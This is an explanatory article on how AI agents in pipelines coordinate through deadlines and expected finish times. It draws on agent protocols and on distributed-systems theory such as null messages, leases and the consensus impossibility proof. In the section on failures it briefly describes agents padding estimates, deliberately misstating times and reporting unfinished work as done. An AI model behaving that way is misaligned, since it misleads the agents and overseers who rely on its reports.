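# Timing Promises as a Means of Coordination Among AI Agents

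## What is a timing promise, and where do AI agents rely on one?

A timing promise is one agent's statement that a specified event will happen by a specified time. Other agents act on it without exchanging further messages. A railway timetable works this way, since passengers and connecting trains arrive at the stated times without checking with the driver.

An AI agent, as the term is used here, is a program built around a large language model. It runs in a loop in which the model reads its instructions and the record of what has happened so far, picks an action (such as searching the web, running code, or messaging another agent), reads the result, and picks again, until it returns an answer. Several agents often share one job, and they form a pipeline when some need others' results before they can do their part. Nobody fixes the number of rounds in advance, so it is hard to know how long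 a step will take until it is over. An agent further down the line therefore has to keep checking for the result or needs an expected finish time. A timing promise doesn't have to be intentional. A scheduler entry that starts a program every morning at eight counts as one if other programs rely on it.

"Timing promise" is not an established term, and research on the subject is spread across several fields. Computer scientists who study distributed systems have proved what clocks and deadlines can and cannot do for processes that exchange messages. Researchers on multi-agent systems built planners that traded deadlines decades before language models existed. Economists have studied how to get honest estimates from people who gain by giving false ones. Experiments on how language-model agents handle time are recent. These results concern different kinds of system, so a theorem about processes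 that fail by stopping does not automatically apply to an agent that keeps running and reports a task as done when its output file is empty.

### What a full promise states

In a pipeline of three agents, for example, a research agent might promise data by 10:00. An analyst agent starts at 10:00 and promises a report by 12:00, and a publishing agent posts the report at 12:00.

The first of these promises, written out in full, has five parts. The first three are who is bound to whom (the research agent to the analyst), what will happen (a complete table of figures will be in a shared folder), and by when (10:00, on a clock that both can read). The fourth is what silence means. No word before 10:00 means that the work is on course, and no file at 10:00 means that the promise has failed. The fifth is what happens if the promise fails. The analyst might wait until 10:15, work from yesterday's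 figures and say so in the report, or tell the publishing agent to hold the noon post. The last two parts are easy to leave out because they matter only when something goes wrong. Without them, the analyst starts at 10:00 on whatever is in the folder, which may be yesterday's file.

Suppose all three agents begin at 08:00. With promises, the research agent sends the analyst a promise and later a result, and the analyst does the same for the publishing agent, for a total of four messages. Without promises, each waiting agent asks for status every five minutes. The analyst asks 24 times by 10:00 and the publishing agent asks 48 times by 12:00. Each question gets an answer, for a total of 144 messages, with the last answers carrying the results. In general, a wait of *T* minutes with a question every *p* minutes takes 2*T*/*p* messages, while a promise and its delivery take two, however long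 the wait.

The extra messages let the analyst react sooner. If the research agent crashes at 09:02, an analyst that keeps asking has reason to suspect a problem at 09:05, but one that relies on the promise doesn't find out until 10:00. If the data are ready at 09:20, the first analyst can start by 09:25, while the second sits idle for forty minutes.

A third design uses fewer messages than either of these. The research agent promises no time and sends the data in a single message when they are ready. But this gives the other agents no stated time to plan around. An analyst with no data at 11:00 cannot tell whether they are late, and the publishing agent cannot tell its readers to expect anything at noon. Timing promises save no messages compared with a plain notification, so saving messages is only part of the case for them.

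### Deadlines in earlier agent systems

Agents' messages have included deadlines since at least 1980, when Reid Smith published the contract net protocol. In this protocol, a manager program announces a task, other programs bid for it, and the manager awards the contract to the best bidder. Each announcement includes an expiration time, after which the manager need not consider bids. This deadline applies only to bids and does not commit the winner to finishing the task by a particular time.

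*Designing a Family of Coordination Algorithms* (Decker and Lesser, 1995) presents Generalized Partial Global Planning (GPGP) for teams of cooperating programs. GPGP centres on promises about the work itself. Its agents send each other commitments about particular tasks, whereas agents in its predecessor, Partial Global Planning, sent complete schedules at one fixed level of detail. In some commitments, the sender promises only to do a task. A deadline commitment adds a time and a minimum quality, and implies that the other agent will receive the result by that time.

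Decker and Lesser describe a case with two agents, X and Y. Y notices that finishing one of its tasks early enough would help X with a task. Y checks its own scheduler and finds that it can finish by time 7 with a quality of at least 45. It then sends X a promise, which X receives with a deadline of 8 because a message takes one unit of time to arrive. X is not told which method Y will use and does not need to know. By the same reasoning, if the research agent in the pipeline above expects to finish at 10:00 and needs five minutes to copy the files, it should promise 10:05.

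A GPGP agent may break a commitment. When its scheduler cannot satisfy every commitment, it returns several schedules, each with a list of the commitments it would violate and, where one exists, a substitute such as a later time or a lower quality. The agent chooses the schedule with the highest total value, counting what a commitment is worth to other agents where it has that information, and tells the affected agents about the change. Each commitment also has a rating for how hard it would be to reschedule around. A result that another task requires is rated less negotiable than one that only helps.

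One revised promise could in principle force another, and so on through the team. Decker and Lesser held that this generally does not happen, because less important commitments break first, local schedulers can absorb a change in several ways, and agents with their own deadlines have limited time for rescheduling. They had observed this damping in earlier work but still planned to analyse it, so it is an observation about their simulated teams, not a general result.

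In GPGP, a pause can replace a message. If two agents commit to the same redundant task, each waits for as long as a message takes to arrive and then applies the same tie-breaking rule. If the channel is reliable, both reach the same choice, so the losing agent need not send a retraction.

All of this depends on Decker and Lesser's explicit assumption that agents believe what they are told and do not intentionally lie. GPGP can therefore handle an agent that runs late and says so, but not one that deliberately gives a false time.

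### Scheduled runs and timeouts

The most common timing promise in current agent software is the scheduled run. With Cloudflare's *Schedule tasks*, a developer can have an agent call one of its own functions after a delay, on a given date, or on a repeating schedule. Cloudflare stores the schedule in a database, so it survives a restart. Work already under way is less protected, because the platform evicts an idle agent after roughly 70 to 140 seconds without requests, messages or alarms, which stops anything still running. A developer can prevent this eviction with a heartbeat, a short signal sent at regular intervals to show that a process is running, but a crash or a new deployment still ends the work.

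Docker's *Scheduler Tool* lets an agent set its own schedule. The agent registers an instruction, such as a reminder to fetch new data, receives it back at the set time, and then decides how to act. These schedules fire only while the session runs, and a restart erases them. If a publishing agent scheduled a noon post at 08:00 and restarted at 11:00, it would post nothing, whereas Cloudflare's stored schedule would still fire. Two agents can also act at different times without either failing, because a Docker schedule marked "hourly" counts from its creation, so one created at 09:10 fires at 10:10 and not on the hour. Docker rejects repeating intervals shorter than a minute because each firing typically requires a call to the language model, and constant status checks by the model would likewise require many calls.

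Both tools let an agent promise when it will start, but neither gives other agents the finishing time, which the next agent in a pipeline needs.

A timeout is the time an agent will wait before it treats another as failed. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that connects AI agents to tools and data. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of its development kits. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) specifies that the program sending a request should set a timeout and, when it expires, cancel the request and stop waiting. The sender may restart the clock whenever the other side reports progress, but it should still enforce a maximum, because a faulty server could otherwise keep reporting progress without ever returning a result. If the answer arrives after the cancellation, the sender should ignore it.

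The waiting agent chooses this time limit, and the working agent may not have agreed to it or even know about it. If an analyst sends a request at 08:00 with a 90-minute limit, it will cancel the job at 09:30, even if the job would have been ready at 10:00. With a promise, the working agent chooses the time. It usually knows better than the waiting agent how long the work will take, but it may have reasons to misstate this.

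### What agents can say about time in current protocols

MCP handles long jobs through an extension. *Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026) specifies how a server can answer a request with a task number instead of a result, so that the client can come back for the result later. The task includes when the server created it, when it last changed, how often the client should ask about it, and a "time to live", which is how long the server promises to keep the task after creating it. Once that time runs out, the client may treat the task as unusable, and the server may mark it as failed or delete it. The time to live therefore limits how long it makes sense to wait, but it doesn't predict when the work will end. The server may also change it during the task.

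The extension's worked examples use a polling interval of five seconds. At that rate, the analyst and the publishing agent would together send 4,320 status requests in one morning. Polling takes little compute because ordinary client code can do it without calling the language model. A client can also subscribe to notices of changes if the server offers them. Either way, the client doesn't learn in advance when the result will come.

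The closest thing to a timing promise in the core of MCP covers a server's list of tools, which is much smaller than a job. According to the list of changes from the Model Context Protocol (2026), the July 2026 release requires a server to state how many milliseconds this list stays fresh, so that clients can reuse it and ask less often. The value is only a hint, but it works like a promise. It also works much like a lease, which is a permission that ends at a stated time unless its holder renews it. The same release removed "ping", the message one side could use to check that the other still responded.

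The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, lets agents hand tasks to other agents, often across company lines. The Agentic AI Foundation describes the protocol's basic assumption as opacity, meaning that a client sees the other agent's self-description, a task number and the task's successive states, but not the plan behind them. A stated finishing time would be especially useful here because the client has no way to work one out. Yet the version 1 data model, as set out in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, includes time only in the timestamp of a status and in a filter for finding tasks that changed after a given moment. It has no field for a deadline or an expected finish, and no state for "late", so a task that is three hours overdue is still marked "working".

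Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a call by default returns only when the task ends or needs further input. To avoid waiting, a client has to poll, subscribe to updates or arrange for notifications.

An agent can still write "data by 10:00" in the text of a message. A2A also allows free-form metadata and extensions, and MCP tasks have a free-text status line. A language model that receives such a sentence can read it and act on it, but the software that routes tasks and raises alarms cannot unless somebody writes code for that particular pair of agents.

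An older message format, published in 2002 by the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, included an optional "reply-by" field for the latest time by which the sender would like an answer. This is a request, not a promise, and it covers only the reply, which may come long before the work is done. But it gives a future time in a form any program can read. The standard task records in the two current protocols lack even this field.

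*A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that gives each delegated task a record, which both agents must accept before it binds. The record names the two parties, the outcome and the version of the agreement, and its terms include a condition for starting, a test for completion, a budget and the timing. It has nine possible states. If the deadline passes with nothing resolved, the record becomes "expired". If the delegating agent checks and finds that a due outcome is missing, the record becomes "violated", and that agent can look for a replacement. When the other agent claims to have finished, the delegating agent must verify the evidence against the agreed test before the record closes. Such a record contains most of the elements of a full promise, and a human supervisor could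 read it too.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the mechanism on teams of sixteen agents, with the tools split among them so that no agent could finish alone. Using GPT-5.4, the teams scored 72.8 on Claw-Eval, a benchmark of multi-step service tasks with injected failures, compared with 66.5 for the best competing method. When the researchers removed the sequence of states, the score fell to 56.6. They did not test removing only the timing terms, so the experiment supports explicit commitments in general but does not show how much of the gain is due to deadlines.

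### Three ways of failing

The clearest failure of a timing promise is a missed deadline, which means the promised event has not happened by the promised time. If the folder is empty at 10:00, the research agent has missed its deadline, whether it crashed, misjudged the work or waited on a slow website.

Padding means promising a later finish time than the agent expects, or filling spare time so that the work ends at the deadline. A research agent that expects to finish at 09:00 and promises 10:00 has padded by an hour. Some margin is sensible when running times vary, and an outside observer can't easily tell whether an agent added it out of prudence or laziness.

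A misreport is a false statement about time. It may be an estimate that the agent does not believe, a wrong timestamp, or a report of "done" when the work is unfinished. A bad clock or a careless check can cause the last two without any intent to deceive. An honest estimate that turns out wrong is not a misreport, although it may well lead to a missed deadline.

Distributed computing theory has terms for such problems. It classifies faults by what the faulty member does, and distinguishes two kinds of guarantee and three assumptions about delay.

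| Term | Meaning | Example in the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Crash fault | A member stops and does nothing more | The research agent's process dies at 09:20 |
| Timing fault | A member acts too late or too early | The data arrive at 10:25 |
| Byzantine fault | A member behaves in any way at all, including telling different members different things | The research agent tells the analyst "ready at 10:00" and the publishing agent "not before 14:00" |
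| Safety | Nothing wrong is ever decided | The publishing agent never posts a report built on incomplete data |
| Liveness | Something is eventually decided | Sooner or later a report goes out, or a notice that there will be none |
| Synchronous system | Delays have a known bound | Every step is sure to end within an hour, and all three agents know it |
| Asynchronous system | Delays have no bound | A request to an outside service may take a second or a week |
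| Partially synchronous system | The bound is unknown, or holds only from some unknown moment on | The service is down for an unknown time, and afterwards answers every request within a minute |

Safety and liveness conflict at the noon deadline. Posting only complete reports is safe, but the publishing agent may never post anything, whereas posting whatever exists at 12:00 ensures that something always goes out, though some of it will be wrong. Somebody has to choose between these before the deadline and state the choice in the fifth part of the promise.

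The timing model affects how far a promise can be relied on. "Data by 10:00" is a guarantee only if the research agent can put a limit on its own delays. An agent that depends on outside websites and a shared model service usually cannot, so its promise is closer to a forecast. In a fully asynchronous system, the analyst cannot infer from an empty folder that anything has gone wrong. This difficulty underlies a famous proof about the limits of agreement.

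The two vocabularies only partly overlap. A missed deadline can come from a crash fault or a timing fault, and theorists would classify most misreports as Byzantine faults, even when the cause is an innocent bug. Padding does not fit any category in the table, because an agent that pads still delivers what it promised at the time it promised, although the pipeline runs slower than it needs to.

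## How can a clock take the place of a message?

In the pipeline described above, if the research agent sends no warning by 10:00, the data are on track. The analyst can rely on this only if it knows how long to wait for a warning, because one sent at 10:00 may still be in transit at 10:03. Leslie Lamport worked out how long the wait must be in *Using Time Instead of Timeout for Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems* (1984).

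### Reading silence at a stated time

Lamport assumes that when an event makes one process send a message to another, the message arrives within a time δ, provided that both processes and the link between them work. He also assumes that the clocks of any two working processes differ by at most ε, and that the receiver can tell which process sent a message. Otherwise, one faulty process could impersonate the rest.

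Let δ be 5 minutes and ε 1 minute. The research agent and the analyst agree beforehand that the research agent will send a warning if the table is incomplete at 10:00, and will send nothing if it is complete. (A file in the folder proves nothing, since it may be old or half written.) The exchange then has three steps:

1. When its own clock reads 10:00, the research agent checks the table. If the table is incomplete, it sends a warning stamped 10:00.
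2. The analyst waits until its own clock reads *T* + δ + ε, where *T* is the agreed time. Here that is 10:06.
3. If exactly one message stamped 10:00 has arrived from the research agent, the analyst acts on it. Otherwise the analyst treats the silence as a null message, which under their agreement means that the table is ready.

A null message is the information a receiver gets from the absence of a message at a time when the sender would have sent one if things had been different. The receiver has to wait long enough to cover both the maximum clock difference and the maximum delivery time, because the two can add up. If the research agent's clock is a minute behind the analyst's, a warning sent at 10:00 by the research agent's clock leaves at 10:01 by the analyst's. If it then takes the full five minutes, it arrives at 10:06 by the analyst's clock.

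Null messages can also pass through intermediaries. Over a path of *n* links, the receiver waits until *T* + *n*δ + ε, so the publishing agent, two links away, could interpret the research agent's silence at 10:11. The clock error ε is added only once because the agents in between forward what they receive without checking the time.

If clocks tick every nanosecond, a process can in this sense send a billion messages a second, nearly all of them without transmitting anything. In a later note on the paper, Lamport called this idea "something of a gimmick", used to justify a paper whose main subject was a general way to build reliable systems from agreement algorithms. Other researchers have since studied it in its own right.

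Lamport points out a weakness in this method. A process that has halted also sends nothing, so a null message can mean "I have failed". If the research agent crashes at 09:20, it sends no warning at 10:00, and at 10:06 the analyst concludes that the table is ready. A malfunctioning agent that sends two warnings stamped 10:00 causes the same mistake, because the method treats anything other than exactly one message as silence.

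The two agents can avoid this by reversing the code, so that the research agent sends "ready" when the table is complete and silence means that there are no data. If the research agent crashes, the analyst then correctly concludes that there are no data. The reversed code requires a message on every successful day, whereas the original requires none on those days but is unsafe when the sender crashes.

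The limit δ includes the time the sender needs to process the event and produce the message, as well as the transmission time, and it must hold whatever else the sender is doing. Where no absolute limit exists, Lamport suggests choosing δ so that almost all messages arrive in time, and counting any later message as a failure. A larger δ makes such failures rarer, but the receiver must wait longer before it can conclude anything from silence. If δ were 30 minutes, the analyst could not start before 10:31.

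### Permissions that end without a message

In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) used the clock to end a computer's permission to use its local copy of a file from a shared server. When the server changes a file, a computer may keep using its old copy. A lease prevents this because the server promises not to change the file before a stated time unless the leaseholder agrees.

Liskov's (1991) survey of algorithms that use synchronised clocks describes how this works. A computer receives a lease along with its copy of the file. When somebody wants to change the file, the server asks all the holders to give up their leases and makes the change once they have. If a holder has crashed or the network is down, the server waits for that holder's lease to expire before making the change. The holder also stops using its copy when the lease expires, so the permission ends on both sides without a message.

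In the pipeline, the research agent could give the analyst a lease on the table until 11:00. If the analyst crashes at 10:20, the research agent waits forty minutes before making its corrections. Liskov compares leases with two alternatives. The analyst could ask before every use whether the table is current, but this is a lease of zero length and saves little communication. Or the research agent could wait until the analyst releases the table, but this is an infinite lease, and a crashed analyst would block all corrections. Gray and Cheriton found that short leases performed well for file access in a system called V. Short leases also reduce the time lost to a crash, though holders have to renew them more often.

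According to Gray and Cheriton, non-Byzantine failures affect only the system's speed, not its correctness. A wrong clock is more dangerous because, if the analyst's clock is slow or the research agent's is fast, the analyst may still be using the table after the research agent has started to change it.

This is one reason Liskov generally advises depending on synchronised clocks for speed but, where possible, not for correctness. Synchronisation programs are very likely, but not certain, to keep clocks close together, and an operator can still set a clock wrongly by hand. Liskov accepts exceptions when correctness already depends on other unlikely events not happening, or when another part of the system can repair the damage. In Thor, an object database, servers compare version numbers before making a transaction's changes permanent, so if a bad clock lets a lease run too long, the worst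 outcome is an abandoned transaction. The analyst could do the same by starting at 10:06, relying on the silence, and then checking the table's version number with the research agent before sending the report. A bad clock could still waste the analyst's work, but the check would keep stale figures out of the report.

Some leases work even when the two sides disagree about the time of day, provided that their clocks run at nearly the same rate. Suppose the research agent grants "sixty minutes" instead of "until 11:00". The analyst counts from when it sent its request, and the research agent counts from when it replied. Since the reply cannot come before the request, the analyst's hour ends first, given a small allowance for the difference in rates. Liskov shows that this works only if the agent that must respect the limit started the exchange. The freshness time that MCP servers attach to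 their lists of tools is such an interval, so a client that counts from its own request does not need to agree with the server on the time of day.

### Inferring what another agent has done

A clock is enough by itself only when nothing about the event is uncertain. *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (Ben-Zvi, 2011) gives the example of Zoe, who is to pick up Xerxes for the cinema at 7:45. If Zoe is certain to come, Xerxes only has to look at the clock. But if her coming depends on her meetings ending by 6:50, he cannot tell from the clock whether she will come. Similarly, when a research agent may not finish by 10:00, the analyst needs some information about whether it did, through either a message or a meaningful silence.

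Ben-Zvi's thesis, supervised by Yoram Moses, establishes exactly what information is needed. It assumes that processes are reliable and share a clock, and that every channel has a known maximum delay. A process "knows" a fact if the fact is true in every possible run in which the process would be in its current state.

The main example concerns a frozen bank account. Bob, at headquarters, will reactivate the account when he learns that its owner, Charlie, has made a deposit. Alice has a cheque from Charlie and will pay a fine if she tries to cash it before the account is active again. Messages from Charlie take at most 10 days to reach Bob and at most 12 to reach Alice. On day 0 Charlie makes the deposit and writes to both. Bob gets his message on day 2 and reactivates the account immediately, while Alice gets hers on day 4. Alice does not know that Bob has already heard, but she knows that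 he will hear by day 10, so she can cash the cheque that day without a message from him.

Alice can act earlier if Charlie also writes to Susan, Bob's supervisor, whose messages reach Bob within 4 days. Susan hears on day 3 and passes the news to Bob and Alice. When Susan's message reaches Alice on day 8, Alice can work out that Bob must have heard by day 7, so she cashes the cheque at once.

In another variant, Susan writes to Alice every day until she hears about the deposit, and her messages take at most 5 days to arrive. Susan hears on day 2 and stops writing. By day 7 Alice can tell that Susan sent nothing on day 2. This means Susan had heard by day 2 and Bob by day 6, so Alice can cash the cheque on day 7 even though nobody has sent her a message about the deposit.

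Ben-Zvi describes these inferences with two relations between points, where a point (*i*, *t*) is process *i* at time *t*.

- **Syncausality** traces how information can travel in a particular run. It links one point to another through any sequence of three kinds of step: time passing at one process, an actual message from sending to receipt, and a null message from the moment when *i* sends nothing to *j* until the maximum delay on that channel has passed.
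- A **bound guarantee** links (*i*, *t*) to (*j*, *t*′) if *t* + *D*(*i*, *j*) ≤ *t*′. Here *D*(*i*, *j*) is the smallest total of maximum delays along any route from *i* to *j*. It depends only on the network, so a third party can calculate it without hearing from *j*.

Ben-Zvi proved that a process can know about an unpredictable event only if a syncausal chain leads from the event to that process. When several processes have to respond in a fixed order, the run must also contain a pattern called a centipede. Its body is a syncausal chain from the event to the last process to act. Each earlier process has a leg, which is a bound guarantee that starts at some point on the body and reaches that process by the time of the last action. In the variant where Susan's message arrives on day 8, the body runs from Charlie through Susan to Alice, and one leg runs from Susan on day 3 to Bob.

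No protocol can guarantee the order without a centipede. A centipede is also sufficient if the processes follow a full-information protocol, in which every message contains everything the sender has observed. Under other protocols, the messages may follow the same pattern but leave out the facts the last process needs.

Acting at the same moment requires a different pattern, which Ben-Zvi and Moses (2013) call a broom in *The Shape of Reactive Coordination Tasks*. News of the event reaches a single point, and limits on delivery time guarantee that a message sent from there reaches every member of the group by the moment of action. Suppose the research agent discovers at 10:00 that its source is down, and its messages take at most 5 minutes to reach the analyst and 8 to reach the publishing agent. With a shared clock, all three can switch to yesterday's figures at exactly 10:08 without sending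 acknowledgements. In an asynchronous system, no exchange of messages can guarantee that they switch at the same moment.

Many tasks need looser timing than simultaneous action. Gonczarowski (2012), in *Timely Coordination in a Multi-Agent System*, extended the analysis to upper and lower limits on the time between actions. In one example, two servers must show the same change. Server 2 must update no later than 100 milliseconds after server 1, but server 1 may update up to 300 milliseconds after server 2. Mutual limits like these are also impossible to guarantee without limits on message delay.

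### Ordering events without clocks

Some systems, such as computer chips without a central clock, cannot read the time. Dan, Manohar and Moses showed in *On Using Time Without Clocks via Zigzag Causality* (2017) that such systems can still use known limits on delay to establish when one event happened relative to another.

Suppose that agent C sends messages to A and B at the same moment. The message to A arrives within 20 minutes, and A acts as soon as it arrives. The message to B takes at least 50 minutes. When B receives it, B knows that A acted at least 30 minutes earlier, although B has no clock and has heard nothing from A. In general, B can be sure of a gap of at least *x* if

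*L*(CB) ≥ *U*(CA) + *x*,

where *L* is the minimum delay on a route and *U* the maximum. If the slow route took at least 40 minutes instead of 50, an agent with a timer could still get a 30-minute gap by waiting ten minutes more. An agent without one could not.

The delays can include work as well as transmission. Dan and colleagues represent an action that takes time as a channel from a process to itself, with its own minimum and maximum delay. So B's message could be slow because it has to go through a job that always takes at least 50 minutes.

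The zigzag in the title joins two such forks. C sends messages to A and D, while another agent, E, sends messages to D and B. D happens to receive C's message before E's. Suppose that the delays in minutes are as follows:

| Route | Known limit |
|---|---|
| C to A | At most 20 |
| C to D | At least 30 |
| E to D | At most 10 |
| E to B | At least 25 |

C's message took at most 20 minutes to reach A and at least 30 to reach D, so A acted at least 10 minutes before D heard from C. E's message reached D after C's did and took at most 10 minutes, so E must have sent it after A acted. E's message to B took at least 25 minutes, so B received it more than 25 minutes after A acted, although no chain of messages connects A to B. The general formula adds the minimum delays and subtracts the maximum ones: −20 + 30 − 10 + 25 = 25.

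B can use this result only if it learns that D heard from C before hearing from E, so D has to tell B. Dan and colleagues proved that, when processes immediately pass on everything they know, B can know that the gap is at least *x* if and only if it has learned of a zigzag whose limits add up to at least *x*. A single fork is the simplest zigzag.

### How many agents must stay silent

Goren and Moses (2018), in *Silence*, studied how to interpret silence when senders may have crashed. In their model, processes work in rounds, every message arrives by the end of its round, and at most *f* processes may crash. Suppose each process sends a message unless it knows that some fact is true. If one process is silent, the receiver can conclude only that the fact is true or that the process has crashed. If *f* + 1 processes are silent, at least one of them has not crashed, so the fact must be true.

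Goren and Moses call such a group a silent choir, and they proved that a smaller one is not enough. Their exact condition concerns a process *j* whose starting value is 1, and a process *i* that has received no chain of messages from *j*. If *i* nevertheless knows at time *m* that *j*'s value is 1, then

|*F* ∪ *S*| > *f*.

*F* is the set of processes that crash in that run. *S* contains *j* and every process that a chain of messages from *j* had reached by time *m* − 1, one round earlier. If no process crashes, *F* is empty, so *j* and at least *f* others must have had the news by then.

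For this to work in the pipeline with at most one crash, the research agent needs a partner, such as a checking agent. At 10:00, the research agent messages the checker if the table is complete and warns the analyst if it is not. If the checker has heard nothing by 10:06, it also warns the analyst, and that warning arrives by 10:12. If the analyst has heard from neither agent by 10:12, the table is ready. A crash of the research agent at 09:20 no longer misleads the analyst, because the checker will send a warning.

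This saves no messages when only one analyst is waiting, since the research agent could have sent "ready" to the analyst instead of the checker. It helps when many agents are waiting, because they can all interpret the same silence. This choir informs twenty agents with one message instead of the twenty needed to tell them directly.

Goren and Moses applied the idea to atomic commitment, in which a group of databases must all carry out a transaction or all abandon it. In their STEALTH protocol, every member in favour reports to a coordinator in the first round. If all are in favour, the coordinator informs *f* others in the second round. Those *f* and the coordinator form the choir, and if the third round is silent, everybody commits. With 20 databases and a tolerance of up to two crashes, this takes 21 messages and three rounds. An earlier protocol by Guerraoui and Wang used the same number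 of messages but took 24 rounds. These figures apply only when all members vote in favour and nothing fails. Otherwise, STEALTH needs extra messages and rounds.

Nataf, Goren and Moses (2022) showed in *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* that a choir of the right size is necessary but may not be sufficient. In one example, a source must inform a receiver through three intermediaries, and up to two processes may crash. Messages to the intermediaries cost 1 each, and messages from them to the receiver cost 1,000 each. When all is well, the source sends messages to two intermediaries and nothing to the third, and all three stay silent towards the receiver. The total cost is 2, compared with 1,001 for an ordinary chain of messages.

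The third intermediary is needed, even though the source and the two informed intermediaries already make a choir of three, because the source has no direct channel to the receiver. Without the third intermediary, if both of the others crashed, the receiver would hear nothing even if the source had bad news. With it, the source has another way to pass the bad news on. Nataf and colleagues proved that the exact requirement is that, for every possible set of up to *f* crashed processes, there is a route from the source to the receiver that does not depend on the silence of any process in that set.

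### What variable run times break

All these methods rest on limits that somebody knows in advance. An AI agent whose run time varies can break them in different ways.

| Method | What it assumes | How variable run time breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Null message | Delay within δ, clocks within ε, a working sender | An agent busy with a long step fails to send its warning in time |
| Lease | Clocks or clock rates that stay close, and a holder that stops in time | A step begins before the lease expires and ends after it |
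| Centipede or broom | Reliable processes, a shared clock, a maximum for every delay, and a prompt response to news | No waiting time is long enough to be sure that the other agent has acted |
| Zigzag | Known minimum and maximum delays | A job that ends unusually early makes the inference false, as does one that ends late |
| Silent choir | Rounds of known length and at most *f* crashes | Slow members have to count as failed, and more than *f* may be slow at once |

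A healthy agent can mislead the others when they rely on null messages. Suppose the research agent starts a twenty-minute web search at 09:55 and can do nothing else until it ends. It sends no warning at 10:00, so the analyst takes the silence to mean that the table is ready. The agent has failed by Lamport's definition, even though it is still working normally. Adding more agents to a choir helps only if they don't all slow down together. If they all depend on the same overloaded model service, they may all miss the time for their warnings, so even the silence of *f* + 1 agents does not prove that the table is ready.

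The early finish in the table is a risk only for zigzags. A language-model agent may give up on a task or find a shortcut, so a job that has always taken 50 minutes may take five. B would then conclude that A had acted half an hour ago, even though A might not have received its message yet.

Designers can limit these problems by keeping the language model out of the part that needs a guaranteed response time. A small conventional program could check the table at 10:00 and send the warning if the table is incomplete. δ would then have to cover only that program and the network, however long the research agent takes. If the program might crash, the designer can add a second one or make silence mean "not ready". For leases, the program that controls the folder can refuse any use after the expiry time, so a slow agent cannot overrun its permission. Liskov describes the same arrangement in Kerberos,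 a security system in which the server checks whether a client's ticket has expired because it cannot trust the client to do so.

This makes silence a reliable sign of whether the research agent has kept its promise, but it does not help anyone predict whether the agent will keep it. If messages have no maximum delay either, the analyst can't infer anything from silence, however long it lasts. Ben-Zvi showed that the centipede then reduces to an ordinary chain of messages, so the analyst must wait for a message to arrive.

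## Can other agents tell a late agent from a stopped one?

When delays have no limit, the analyst cannot tell a crashed research agent from a late one, but it can often carry on with yesterday's figures. This uncertainty is a bigger problem when several agents have to act on the same answer, because each may stop waiting for the others at a different time.

Suppose the research agent, the analyst and the publishing agent must decide together whether to publish or hold the noon post. Each starts with a preference based on its own checks, they exchange messages, and all those still working must end with the same choice. This is the consensus problem. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that, without limits on delay, no deterministic procedure can guarantee a decision if even one agent may stop without notice.

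### Why a group can stay undecided

The theorem concerns two or more processes, each starting with a 0 or a 1 (here, "hold" or "publish"). The network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, but it may take any length of time to do so and may deliver messages out of order. The processes have no synchronised clocks and cannot detect that another has stopped.

Fischer and colleagues call a protocol partially correct if no two processes ever decide differently and both answers are possible, which rules out a protocol that always chooses "hold". A partially correct protocol is also totally correct in spite of one fault if some process eventually decides in every run where at most one process stops and every message to a working process arrives. They prove that "no consensus protocol is totally correct in spite of one fault."

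The proof uses snapshots of the whole system, meaning the state of every agent plus all messages in transit. A snapshot is open ("bivalent" in the paper) if both outcomes are still possible from there, and settled ("univalent") if only one is. The outcome can be settled before any agent knows it.

Some starting snapshot must be open. The four starts HHH, PHH, PPH and PPP list the preferences of the research agent, the analyst and the publishing agent, in that order, with H for hold and P for publish. The agents hold if all prefer to hold and publish if all prefer to publish. If every start were settled, HHH would be settled on "hold" and PPP on "publish", so somewhere in the list two neighboring starts would be settled on different outcomes. Say these are PHH and PPH, which differ only in the analyst's preference. If the analyst stops before doing anything, the other two must still decide,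 and they will decide the same way in both cases because they see no difference. So the two starts cannot be settled on different outcomes, which means the four starts cannot all be settled.

Fischer and colleagues next showed that a well-chosen delay can always keep the snapshot open. For any open snapshot and any message waiting for delivery, the message can be held back until other steps have happened, if necessary, and then delivered with the snapshot still open.

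To see why, suppose that delivering a message *m* to the analyst always settles the outcome. Delivery at some moments would settle it on "hold" and at others on "publish", so there must be two moments, one step apart, at which delivery gives different outcomes. If another agent takes that step, the step and the delivery can happen in either order with the same result, because neither affects the other. A snapshot settled on "hold" could then lead to one settled on "publish", which is impossible. So the analyst itself must take the step, for example by reading another message, *m*′. The group will hold if the analyst reads *m* straight away, and publish if it reads *m*′ and then *m*.

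If the analyst falls silent just before this step, it may have crashed, so the protocol must let the other two agents decide without it. But the analyst may only be slow. If the others choose "hold", it could wake and read *m*′ and then *m*, after which the group should publish. If they choose "publish", it could read *m* first, after which the group should hold. Either choice can turn out wrong, so the assumption was false.

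Repeating the delay produces an endless run in which the agents take turns. Each turn ends with one agent receiving its oldest message and the snapshot still open. Every message eventually arrives and no agent stops. The group fails to decide only because its protocol has to allow for a crash, even though none occurs in this run.

A crash before the start is easier to handle. Fischer and colleagues give a protocol that always reaches a decision if a majority of processes are running at the start and none of them stops later. Three agents can therefore reach a decision if one never starts and the other two keep running, but they can't be sure of reaching one if an agent may stop halfway.

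### What the theorem does not cover

The proof assumes that agents always respond to the same messages in the same way. Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer (1987), in *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus*, point to randomised protocols that reach a decision in finite time with probability 1. Members that still disagree can toss coins until the results match.

Language models usually sample their words at random, which differs from using chance to break ties and can make agreement harder. In the theorem, a decision is final once made, but *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) describes groups of agents whose apparent agreement may dissolve as they continue to reason. It also notes that current systems often stop after a fixed number of rounds.

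The theorem also does not apply to a pipeline that needs no joint decision, such as one where the publishing agent alone chooses and the others follow. But if that agent falls silent, another has to take over, and the candidates must agree on which one. Burrows (2006), in *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems*, treats choosing a main server from a set of equals as a case of consensus. Google built Chubby largely for this purpose.

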